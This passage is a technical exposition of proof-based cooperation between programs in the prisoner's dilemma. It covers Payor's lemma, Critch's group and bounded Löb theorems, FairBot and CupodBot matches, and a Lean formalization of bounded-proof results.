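For ordinary provability, the lemma and the theorem apply to exactly the same sentences. Lines 1 to 4 turn the lemma's assumption into that of Löb's theorem, □x → x. Conversely, Löb's theorem stated inside PA gives □(□x → x) → □x, so the lemma's assumption follows from □x → x. *Comparing Payor and Löb* calls □x "belief" and □(□x → x) "trust", and observes that Löb's theorem makes the two equivalent.

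Critch estimates that his proof of group cooperation takes about 6 lines, compared with about 18 for one that starts by proving Löb's theorem. The comparison depends on including the proof of Löb's theorem, because someone who already accepts the theorem can go straight from line 4 to line 6.

Kripke's possible worlds give another way to compare the proofs. In this setting, □φ is true at a world if φ is true at every world it sees. A reader of Critch's post proved the lemma this way. Suppose x is false at some world u. By the lemma's assumption, □(□x → x) is also false at u, so u sees a world v where □x is true and x is false. But since x is false at v, the same reasoning shows that v sees a world where x is false, which contradicts □x at v. The argument looks only two worlds beyond u. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* counts two levels for a match between two of Payor's programs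 and four for a match between FairBots.

The weaker requirements could be useful for agents that reason with probabilities, since Löb's theorem fails in some probabilistic theories. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* proves a probabilistic version of the lemma but leaves open whether the assumptions are reasonable.

### What the three theories have in common

The sentences that satisfy □_E form the intersection of the three theories. Critch points out that the proof doesn't require this intersection to be a theory with its own axioms, but often it is. Suppose that each theory is PA with one extra axiom: α for T_A, β for T_B and γ for T_C. (Any finite number of extra axioms can be joined into one with "and".) The intersection is then

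PA + (α ∨ β ∨ γ),

where ∨ means "or". To see why, note that T_A proves φ exactly when PA proves α → φ. All three theories therefore prove φ exactly when PA proves that φ follows from each of α, β and γ, which is the same as proving (α ∨ β ∨ γ) → φ.

For example, PA+1 and PA + ¬Con(PA) contradict each other. Their intersection is PA with the axiom Con(PA) ∨ ¬Con(PA), which PA already proves, so the intersection is exactly PA. Adding a third theory that includes PA doesn't change this. PA can prove that □_E is equivalent to □ for such a group. The agents over PA+1 and PA + ¬Con(PA) then each cooperate if their own theory proves □E → E, and by the theorem both theories prove it.

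If one theory includes another, leaving out the larger one doesn't change the intersection. For instance, the intersection of PA+1, PA+2 and ZFC consists of the theorems of PA+1.

ZFC's theorems about numbers are not PA plus finitely many axioms. If they were, ZFC could prove that finite extension consistent, and the extension would then prove its own consistency. The discussion under Critch's post dealt with theories of this kind. One reader worried that the disjunction of axioms would be infinitely long, and then proposed a solution. For any finite sets of axioms a, b and c from the three theories, the new theory has the axiom

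(all of a) ∨ (all of b) ∨ (all of c).

Another reader objected that a single proof could then mix axioms from different theories. If b and c contained only a tautology, such as "0 = 0 or not", every axiom in a would seem to become an axiom of the new theory. The first reader replied that the new axiom is only the disjunction of a with a tautology, which is itself a tautology and doesn't imply a. The second reader withdrew the objection.

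The new theory proves exactly the sentences that all three theories prove. Each of the three theories proves one of the alternatives in every new axiom, and therefore the axiom itself, so the new theory proves nothing outside the intersection. Conversely, if all three theories prove φ, their proofs use finite sets of axioms a, b and c. Since φ follows from each set, it also follows from the new axiom for a, b and c. A commenter compared this to multiplying each polynomial in one set by each polynomial in another. The products are all zero exactly where all the polynomials in at least one of the sets are zero.

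Critch agreed that he should have mentioned finite extensions, but noted that the theorem holds without them. The lemma requires only the two conditions on □_E, and these hold however many axioms the theories have.

### Three FairBots

Each agent could instead use FairBot's rule and cooperate if it proves that the other two will:

- □_A(B ∧ C) → A
- □_B(A ∧ C) → B
- □_C(A ∧ B) → C

According to Critch, a simpler rule of this sort also leads to cooperation, but the proof is harder to follow because A reasons about B's reasoning about C's reasoning, and so on. We can avoid this nesting by treating E as one sentence and using Löb's theorem. Assume PA proves that all three theories include PA.

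1. PA ⊢ □E → (□_A(B ∧ C) ∧ □_B(A ∧ C) ∧ □_C(A ∧ B)), because a PA-proof of E gives a proof of each part in every theory.
2. PA ⊢ □E → E, from line 1 and the three rules.
3. PA ⊢ E, by Löb's theorem.

So the three FairBots also cooperate. If their theories are sound, a single defector makes every FairBot in the group defect.

### Cooperation when no argument for it exists

Critch's agents also cooperate if they can prove that the theories *don't* all prove E, because the implication □_E E → E is true whenever its first part is false. One reader of the post asked whether this was a feature or a bug. Another found the property self-destructive and wondered why any agent would adopt it.

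Payor replied with the two-agent rule, in which A cooperates if it proves □A → B. Suppose that B always defects. A would cooperate by mistake if its theory proved ¬□A, the statement that the theory has no proof of A. A consistent theory can't prove this about any sentence. If it proved ¬□A, it would also prove □A → A, and so, by Löb's theorem, A. It would then prove □A, which contradicts ¬□A. Payor suggested that two odd features of the formalism may be cancelling each other out, and that a better mathematical account of provability might avoid both.

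He was more confident in the idea behind the rule. Alice's decision determines what Bob will find when he reasons about her. She can therefore assume that he finds a proof of her cooperation and check whether he would then cooperate. This stops the regress of Alice thinking about Bob thinking about her. The implication □A → B is a rough substitute for "if Alice visibly cooperated, Bob would too".

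The discussion also includes a proof that the two-agent program is never exploited. Suppose A cooperates if *and only if* it finds its proof, so A ↔ □(□A → B), where the proofs are in PA and □ means provability in PA.

1. PA ⊢ A → □A, by the third derivability condition, as for Payor's first program.
2. PA ⊢ A → □□A, from line 1 and the third condition.
3. PA ⊢ A → (□□A → □B), from A's definition and the second condition.
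4. PA ⊢ A → □B, from lines 2 and 3.

If A cooperates, PA proves that B cooperates. If PA is sound, B does cooperate. Unlike the proof that two such programs cooperate, this safety proof uses the third condition.

### How a defector can exploit the group rule

Payor's reply is about a theory that reasons about its own proofs. In Critch's rule, however, T_A reasons about what all three theories prove, and it may be strong enough to show that they don't all prove E. The following example is worked out from the definitions.

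Suppose A uses PA+1, B uses PA + ¬Con(PA), and C always defects, although its file contains a checker for ZFC. Suppose also that A and B defect unless their rules make them cooperate. As before, □_E amounts to □. PA proves that C defects, so PA refutes E, and □_E E is equivalent to □⊥.

| Agent | Theory | Does it prove □_E E → E? | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | PA+1 | yes | cooperates |
| B | PA + ¬Con(PA) | no | defects |
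| C | ZFC, unused | irrelevant | defects |

PA+1 proves ¬□⊥, so it proves the implication and A cooperates. B's theory proves □⊥, so if it proved the implication, it would also prove E. But it refutes E and is consistent, so it can't prove the implication, and B defects. A is therefore exploited despite having the true axiom, and B is safe with the false one.

If PA can prove that some member of the group defects, A cooperates exactly when T_A proves that at least one of the three theories is consistent. A defector can get A to cooperate through its choice of the checker in its file. Suppose that A and B use ZFC, and that C defects and its file contains a checker for PA. ZFC proves that PA is consistent, so A and B cooperate. If C's file contained a checker for ZFC instead, A and B would defect.

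Critch presents the theorem as a result about unexploitable cooperation. That description is right if all three agents use the same sound theory, because Löb's theorem then makes each agent's condition equivalent to a proof of E. *Comparing Payor and Löb* criticizes Löb-based cooperation because it can depend on whether an agent uses PA or PA+1, even if the agent is confident that both are sound. Critch's agents cooperate with each other in either case, but the choice of theory can affect whether a defector exploits them.

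One repair is to require all three theories to prove the condition before any agent cooperates. A's rule becomes

A ↔ □_E(□_E E → E),

and B and C use the same condition. Payor's lemma still shows that all three cooperate. If PA can prove that the theories include PA, Löb's theorem also holds for □_E, so A cooperates only if all three theories prove E. A is then safe if any one of the three theories is sound, even if its own is not. The cost is that every agent has to search for proofs in every member's theory.

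## Proof-searching programs with limited proof length

Most of the FairBots considered so far search through every possible proof. Critch notes in the blog post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3* that such agents are not Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, because no Turing machine can decide in general whether a statement has a proof. A practical FairBot searches only proofs up to some fixed length and defects if it finds none that works.

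The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where LaVictoire and Critch worked, reports that some readers doubted whether all results using halting oracles would carry over to finite computations. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch writes that several people had told him they expected limited versions to cooperate, but he had never seen a satisfactory proof and was a little suspicious, so he wrote one.

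### FairBot with a budget

Fix a theory S that contains PA, and let □_k φ mean that S has a proof of φ with at most k symbols. FairBot_k cooperates if and only if it finds such a proof that its opponent cooperates:

FairBot_k(X) = C ↔ □_k[X(FairBot_k) = C].

FairBot_10 defects even against CooperateBot, because the statement that CooperateBot cooperates already has more than ten symbols. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) expect a similar proof, that DefectBot defects, to fit into a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, in any reasonable proof language.

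Now let two FairBots with the same budget k play each other, and let a_k be the statement that FairBot_k cooperates with its copy. From the source code, S can prove

□_k a_k → a_k.

Löb's theorem requires □a_k → a_k, where □ puts no limit on proof length. The code does not guarantee this, because FairBot_k would never find a proof of a_k if the shortest one had more than k symbols. The argument therefore needs a version of Löb's theorem that tracks proof length.

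### Löb's theorem with limited proofs

Critch proves such a version by attaching costs to the steps of the usual proof. Let lg k be the logarithm of k to base 2, which is roughly the number of binary digits in k, and let O(lg k) stand for any quantity that is at most a fixed multiple of lg k. The costs are:

- *Combining proofs.* A proof of φ → ψ and a proof of φ together give a proof of ψ that is only slightly longer than the two combined.
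- *Filling in a number.* If S proves a statement for all k, then its proof for one particular k needs only O(lg k) symbols, because the general proof stays the same and only the digits of k change.
- *Checking a proof inside S.* If φ has a proof with ℓ symbols, then S can prove □_ℓ φ with at most e(ℓ) symbols. Critch calls e the *proof expansion function*. S must also be able to prove that this bound holds.

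Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f be a computable function. The *parametric bounded Löb theorem* assumes that, for every constant c, f(k) is greater than e(c lg k) once k is large enough. If S proves

□_{f(k)} p(k) → p(k) for all large k,

then there is a number k₂ such that S proves p(k) for all k > k₂.

The proof uses a second function, g, that lies between lg k and f(k). g(k) must eventually exceed every multiple of lg k, but e(g(k)) must stay well below f(k). If f(k) = k and e is a polynomial, g(k) = (lg k)² works.

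1. The diagonal lemma gives a formula ψ(k) such that S proves ψ(k) ↔ (□_{g(k)} ψ(k) → p(k)) for all k.
2. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof with at most g(k) symbols. Then □_{g(k)} ψ(k) has a proof with at most e(g(k)) symbols.
3. These two proofs, combined with one half of the equivalence, give a proof of p(k) with about g(k) + e(g(k)) + O(lg k) symbols.
4. For large k this total is less than f(k), so S proves □_{g(k)} ψ(k) → □_{f(k)} p(k).
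5. By assumption, □_{f(k)} p(k) implies p(k). So □_{g(k)} ψ(k) implies p(k), and by the other half of the equivalence, S proves ψ(k) for all large k.
6. For a particular k, the proof of ψ(k) therefore needs only O(lg k) symbols. This is less than g(k) when k is large, and S can verify it, so S proves □_{g(k)} ψ(k).
7. From ψ(k) and □_{g(k)} ψ(k), S concludes p(k).

For two FairBots, p(k) is a_k and f(k) is k. The theorem then requires k to outgrow e(c lg k), which it does if e is any polynomial, since every power of lg k grows more slowly than k. An exponential e would grow too fast, since if e(ℓ) were 2^ℓ, e(c lg k) would be k^c. Once k is large enough, S has a proof of a_k with O(lg k) symbols, each FairBot finds it, and they cooperate. No published result establishes how large k must be, and Critch and colleagues list calculating the necessary budgets among their open problems.

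*A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (Critch, 2019) presents the same two main results as the preprint, this theorem and the one on cooperation below. In 2022, Critch and colleagues restated the first for a linear e, but with a slip in the condition on f. They require f(k) to exceed c lg k only for *some* positive c, whereas the preprint requires it for every c. For a counterexample, suppose p(k) is the false statement k ≠ k, and f(k) is such a small fraction of lg k that a proof of that length could not contain the digits of k. S can prove that no proof of p(k) is that short, so it proves □_{f(k)} p(k) → p(k) for all large k, but it does not prove p(k). The slip doesn't affect their results about programs, which use only f(k) = k and f(k) = k/2.

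Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, objected that the threshold k₂ might be one of the "infinite" numbers in a non-standard model of PA, which no real program could have as its budget. But by the theorem, k₂ is an ordinary number, and S proves a statement with k₂ written out in digits. S never has to prove that some threshold exists, which is the kind of statement that a non-standard number could satisfy.

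### Why the same argument does not prove defection

A bounded search seems to allow a parallel argument for defection. For any particular k, S can prove

□_k ¬a_k → ¬a_k.

If FairBot_k defects against its copy, S can prove ¬a_k by following the whole run. If it cooperates, S can check that no text of at most k symbols proves ¬a_k. Either way the implication holds, and Löb's theorem appears to show that the FairBots defect.

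This proof is too long. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are 50^k texts of length k, so a proof that lists them all is far longer than k symbols. The bounded theorem uses the proof of the implication at step 5, and the result must fit within g(k) at step 6. The theorem also requires a single proof that covers all large k, but the listing gives a new, longer proof for each k.

A shorter argument needs an assumption about consistency. Suppose ¬a_k has a proof with at most k symbols. If a_k were true, FairBot_k would have found a proof of a_k with at most k symbols, and the two proofs together would give a contradiction with about 2k symbols. So the implication holds if S has no contradiction of that length. To prove the implication for all k at once this way, S would have to prove its own consistency.

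Cooperation needs no such assumption, because FairBot_k returns C as soon as it finds a proof. When Barasz and colleagues introduced FairBot, they noted that a short proof that one program cooperates leads to a short proof that the other does, but that the same is not true of defection, because the formal system cannot prove its own consistency.

### Different code and different budgets

When FairBot_m plays FairBot_n, both defect if either limit on proof length is too small. For example, if m is 10 and n is enormous, FairBot_10 cannot find a proof and defects. FairBot_n then also defects, because a consistent S does not prove that FairBot_10 cooperates.

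A large budget can also be too small for a particular opponent. Let m be a million and let n be a number with more than a million digits. The code of FairBot_n contains n, so the statement that FairBot_n cooperates has more than a million symbols if it includes that code in full. A proof contains the statement it proves, so FairBot_m cannot find one.

Critch avoids this problem by giving each program an allowance that depends on the opponent. If the opponent's code has ℓ symbols, the program searches through proofs with up to k + G(ℓ) symbols, where G is a fixed increasing function. He calls a family of programs A_k *G-fair* if S proves the following for every k and every opponent X, where |X| is the length of X's code:

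□_{k+G(|X|)}[X(A_k) = C] → [A_k(X) = C].

A G-fair program cooperates whenever there is a short enough proof that its opponent cooperates with it. The definition contains only the "if" half of FairBot's rule, so CooperateBot is G-fair, and a G-fair program is not necessarily safe from exploitation.

Critch's theorem on robust cooperation states that for any two G-fair families A_k and B_k, there is a number r such that A_m and B_n cooperate with each other whenever m and n are both at least r. It needs two bounds:

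- *The cost of encoding proofs.* As k grows, it must eventually exceed e(c lg k) for every c. This allows the use of the bounded Löb theorem.
- *The allowance for the opponent's code.* G must grow fast enough to pay for statements that mention the opponent. For the argument that follows, it is enough that G(ℓ) eventually exceeds every fixed multiple of ℓ.

Let p(k) be the statement that A_m and B_n cooperate with each other for all m and n above k. Suppose S has a proof of p(k) with at most k/2 symbols. Filling in particular values of m and n adds O(lg m) + O(lg n) symbols. B_n searches proofs of up to n + G(|A_m|) symbols. Since n is greater than k, half of n covers the original proof, and for large n the other half covers the O(lg n) symbols. G(|A_m|) covers the O(lg m) symbols, because the code of A_m contains the digits of m and so has length at least about lg m. B_n therefore finds a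 proof that A_m cooperates, and by the same calculation A_m finds a proof that B_n cooperates. So □_{k/2} p(k) implies p(k), and the bounded Löb theorem gives p(k) for all large k.

The two programs may have quite different code, but the differences can raise the threshold r, because S has to prove that each program is G-fair and the length of those proofs counts towards the total. Critch and colleagues point out that FairBot will not cooperate with an opponent whose code is too complicated to analyze within its limit on proof length, even if that opponent would have cooperated.

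Running time is a separate problem, because the number of texts to search grows exponentially with the budget. But the theorems hold for any search order, and Critch and colleagues note that the programs finish in a fraction of a second if both try the known proof of cooperation first. Programs with different implementations would need somewhat different proofs, so a practical version would have to search by heuristics. Critch and colleagues conjecture that this is feasible on an ordinary computer and ask how much the two implementations could then differ.

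### FairBot against its mirror image

*CupodBot_k* is FairBot_k with cooperation and defection exchanged, so it cooperates unless it finds a proof with at most k symbols that its opponent defects. Critch and colleagues introduced it and named it after the phrase "Cooperate Unless Proof Of Defection". If S is sound, CupodBot never exploits anyone, since it defects only against defectors. Although it cooperates by default, two CupodBots with large values of k defect against each other. The proof is the one for two FairBots with "defects" in place of "cooperates".

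Critch and colleagues conjectured that when FairBot_k plays CupodBot_k, FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but they could not prove it. With unlimited searches in PA, the answer follows quickly from Gödel's second theorem. If PA were inconsistent, CupodBot would find a proof that FairBot defects, and would itself defect. CupodBot's cooperation therefore implies Con(PA), so PA cannot prove that CupodBot cooperates, and FairBot defects. PA cannot prove that FairBot defects either, because it would have to prove that it has no proof of CupodBot's cooperation, which would imply Con(PA). CupodBot therefore finds no proof of defection and cooperates. This reasoning fails when proof length is limited, because S *can* prove that it has no contradiction with at most k symbols, and the outcome then depends on how long that proof is.

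Duclaux and colleagues settled the match using the symmetry between the two moves. Critch and colleagues had noticed that a simple appeal to symmetry doesn't work, because exchanging the letters C and D in a program leaves its proof checker unchanged. Duclaux and colleagues therefore designed a proof system that treats the moves alike. It is PA with two extra constants, one for each move, and an axiom saying that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without saying which. Exchanging the constants throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length, measured in symbols.

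Programs caused a further difficulty. A sentence about a program refers to it by its code number, and exchanging the two constants does not change a number written in digits. The exchange would turn "FairBot cooperates" into "FairBot defects" when it should produce "CupodBot defects". Duclaux and colleagues solved this by naming each program with an expression that calculates its code from the two constants. Exchanging the constants then turns FairBot's name into CupodBot's. The rest of the argument is short:

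1. A sentence has a proof with at most k symbols exactly when its mirror image does.
2. Two mirror-image programs therefore succeed or fail together in their searches, provided that their opponents are mirror images too. They make opposite moves.
3. The mirror image of FairBot_k against CupodBot_k is CupodBot_k against FairBot_k, which is the same match with the players listed in reverse. So the two programs make opposite moves against each other.
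4. FairBot_k cannot be the one that cooperates, because it never cooperates with a defector.

For every k, FairBot_k defects and CupodBot_k cooperates, so with the payoffs used so far, FairBot gets 3 and CupodBot gets 0. Any proof that FairBot_k defects in this match has more than k symbols, because CupodBot_k would otherwise have found it. The theorem assumes that both programs have the same budget and use this symmetric proof system.

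Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean 4, building on the library by Saitou and Noguchi. Their formalization has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and took about two months. AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it, but a reader only has to trust Lean's core program, the library and ten basic definitions. The largest part, 96,000 lines, concerns how much work it takes to check a proof inside S. Critch and colleagues had assumed that this work grows linearly. Duclaux and colleagues proved that in their system it grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16, which is slow enough for the bounded Löb theorem.

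They also found a mistake in an example that Critch and colleagues had labelled "easy", which stated that the program *DIMCID* cooperates with CooperateBot. DIMCID defects if it finds a proof that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection. Let p be "DIMCID defects" and q be "the opponent defects". The statement DIMCID tries to prove is equivalent to p ∨ q. A short proof of p gives a short proof of p ∨ q, which makes DIMCID defect, so p follows by the bounded Löb theorem. With a large enough limit on proof length, DIMCID therefore defects against every opponent, including CooperateBot.

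### When one program must prove that another's search fails

Duclaux and colleagues determined the outcomes of 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs, counting each program against its own copy. The other nine depend on whether a program can prove, within its proof-length limit, that a proof search has failed.

A proof that a search failed can be longer than any proof the search would have considered. For example, suppose *AntiBot* searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against its copy, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. If S is sound, the search can't succeed, because AntiBot would then cooperate and the proved statement would be false. So the search fails and AntiBot defects. The statement "AntiBot defects" is therefore true, but its shortest proof has more than k symbols.

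*CupodTrollBot* cooperates with every program except CupodBot. It searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent is CupodBot, rather than comparing the texts directly, and cooperates if it finds none. It always cooperates with FairBot_k, but FairBot_k cooperates in return only if it can prove within k symbols that CupodTrollBot will cooperate, which requires proving that CupodTrollBot's search fails. If there is such a proof, both cooperate; otherwise FairBot_k defects and CupodTrollBot gets 0. Nobody knows which happens for large k.

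These open cases lead to a question about consistency. Let Con_S(n) be the statement that S has no contradiction with at most n symbols. Anything can be proved from a contradiction in a few more steps, so if a search for a particular proof finds nothing, S has no contradiction much shorter than the search limit. Duclaux and colleagues show that if FairBot_k finds the proof it needs in one of the open matches, then S can prove Con_S(n), where n is slightly less than k, with only slightly more than k symbols. They call the question of whether S has a proof of Con_S(n) with about n symbols the *bounded consistency problem*.

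S can prove Con_S(n) for every particular n by checking all the texts of that length, but shorter proofs may exist. The known lower bound on the length of a proof is n^ε, for some positive constant ε. Duclaux and colleagues credit it to unpublished work by Harvey Friedman in 1979 and to a 1986 paper by Pavel Pudlák. The bounded Löb argument suggests why such a bound holds. If a contradiction replaces p(k), the assumption of the theorem becomes Con_S(n). If Con_S(n) had a proof so short that the expansion at step 2 still fitted within n symbols, S would prove a contradiction. With an expansion of degree 16, this rules out proofs much shorter than n^(1/16). The answer to the nine matches depends on where the length of the shortest proof falls in the wide range between n^(1/16) and about n symbols.

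The lower bound also shows that CupodBot does better when its proof-length limit is much larger than FairBot's. Suppose FairBot_m plays CupodBot_n, where n is large enough for a proof that lists every step of FairBot_m's search. FairBot_m cooperates only if it finds a proof of at most m symbols that CupodBot_n cooperates. Such a proof would yield a proof of Con_S(k) for some k close to n. Because n is exponentially larger than m, the lower bound rules this out for large m. FairBot_m therefore defects, and CupodBot_n can prove that it does, so CupodBot_n defects too.

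PrudentBot has the same problem in its DefectBot check, for which the unlimited version relies on PA+1. Duclaux and colleagues study a version that must complete each of its two checks with a proof in S of at most k symbols. This PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot_k, or with a copy of itself, if the necessary proof fits within that limit, and defects otherwise. So nobody knows whether it ever cooperates with either when k is large. In 2021 Barasz and colleagues added a note to their paper saying that bounded versions of its results were still unproved.

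A higher proof-length limit for the DefectBot check can replace PA+1. Suppose PrudentBot keeps the limit k for its cooperation check but allows K symbols for its DefectBot check, where K is exponentially larger than k. S can then prove by one general argument that FairBot_k passes the DefectBot check. If FairBot_k defects against DefectBot, a complete record of its failed search proves this in at most K symbols. If it cooperates, it has found a proof that DefectBot cooperates, so S has a short contradiction and therefore a short proof that FairBot_k defects. Either way, the proof PrudentBot needs exists. FairBot_k can establish this with O(lg k) symbols, which leaves only the cooperation check, so for large k the two cooperate as two FairBots would. The disadvantage is that PrudentBot's running time becomes exponential in K.

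### Two theories and two budgets

Critch's theorems, and those of Duclaux and colleagues, assume that both players use the same proof system. The derivation from a common base theory indicates what a theorem for two proof systems would require. The argument below combines that derivation with the bounded Löb theorem.

Let F₁ search for proofs of at most k symbols in T₁, let F₂ do the same in T₂, and let B be the common base of T₁ and T₂. Provable inclusion must now account for proof length. Let t(ℓ) be the maximum length of an ℓ-symbol proof in B after translation into T₁ or T₂.

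1. Suppose B has a proof with f(k) symbols that both programs cooperate.
2. Splitting it into its two halves and translating them gives proofs in T₁ and T₂ with roughly t(f(k)) symbols.
3. If t(f(k)) is comfortably below k, each program finds the proof it needs and cooperates.
4. If B can verify these steps for all large k, the bounded Löb theorem for B shows that both programs cooperate when k is large.

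The function f must be small enough for the translated proofs to fit both budgets, but must grow faster than e(c lg k) for every c. If t and e are polynomials, a small fractional power of k meets both conditions. If translation made proofs exponentially longer, f(k) could be no larger than about lg k, and the bounded Löb theorem would not apply. If the budgets differ, k is the smaller one, and each program needs an allowance for the length of its opponent's code, as before.

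For PA against ZFC, the base is PA, so the FairBot over PA can use the base proof unchanged. The FairBot over ZFC needs the translation, which turns each step of the proof, including each use of induction, into a block of steps whose length is at most a polynomial in the length of the original. By this rough count, t is a polynomial, and PA can verify it, so the two FairBots cooperate once their budgets are large enough. As a made-up example, suppose the shortest suitable proof in PA has a million symbols and its translation has a hundred million. Budgets of one million and one hundred million symbols are then sufficient. The FairBot over ZFC may need less, since ZFC might have a shorter proof.

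ZFC's proofs can be far shorter than PA's. Once ZFC has proved Con(PA), it can prove Con_PA(n) for any particular n by substituting the number, which takes only O(lg n) symbols, while PA needs at least n^ε symbols for some ε > 0. The shorter proofs matter against other opponents, but they don't help a FairBot over ZFC cooperate with a FairBot over PA, because the FairBot over PA still has to find a short proof in PA.

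A limited version of WaitFairBot₀ cooperates if PA has no contradiction with at most 2^k symbols, written Con_PA(2^k), and PA has a proof with at most k symbols that the opponent cooperates. Suppose it plays a FairBot over PA with budget k. A PA proof that the limited program cooperates would also give a PA proof of Con_PA(2^k), which needs at least 2^(εk) symbols for some constant ε > 0. For large k this is far more than the budget, so the FairBot defects, and the limited program then defects too. A FairBot over ZFC with the same budget has a short proof of Con_PA(2^k), so it only remains to prove the second condition, and the bounded Löb theorem shows that the two programs cooperate when k is large. Unlike Con(PA), Con_PA(2^k) is provable in PA for every k, but the proof is too long for the FairBot over PA to find.
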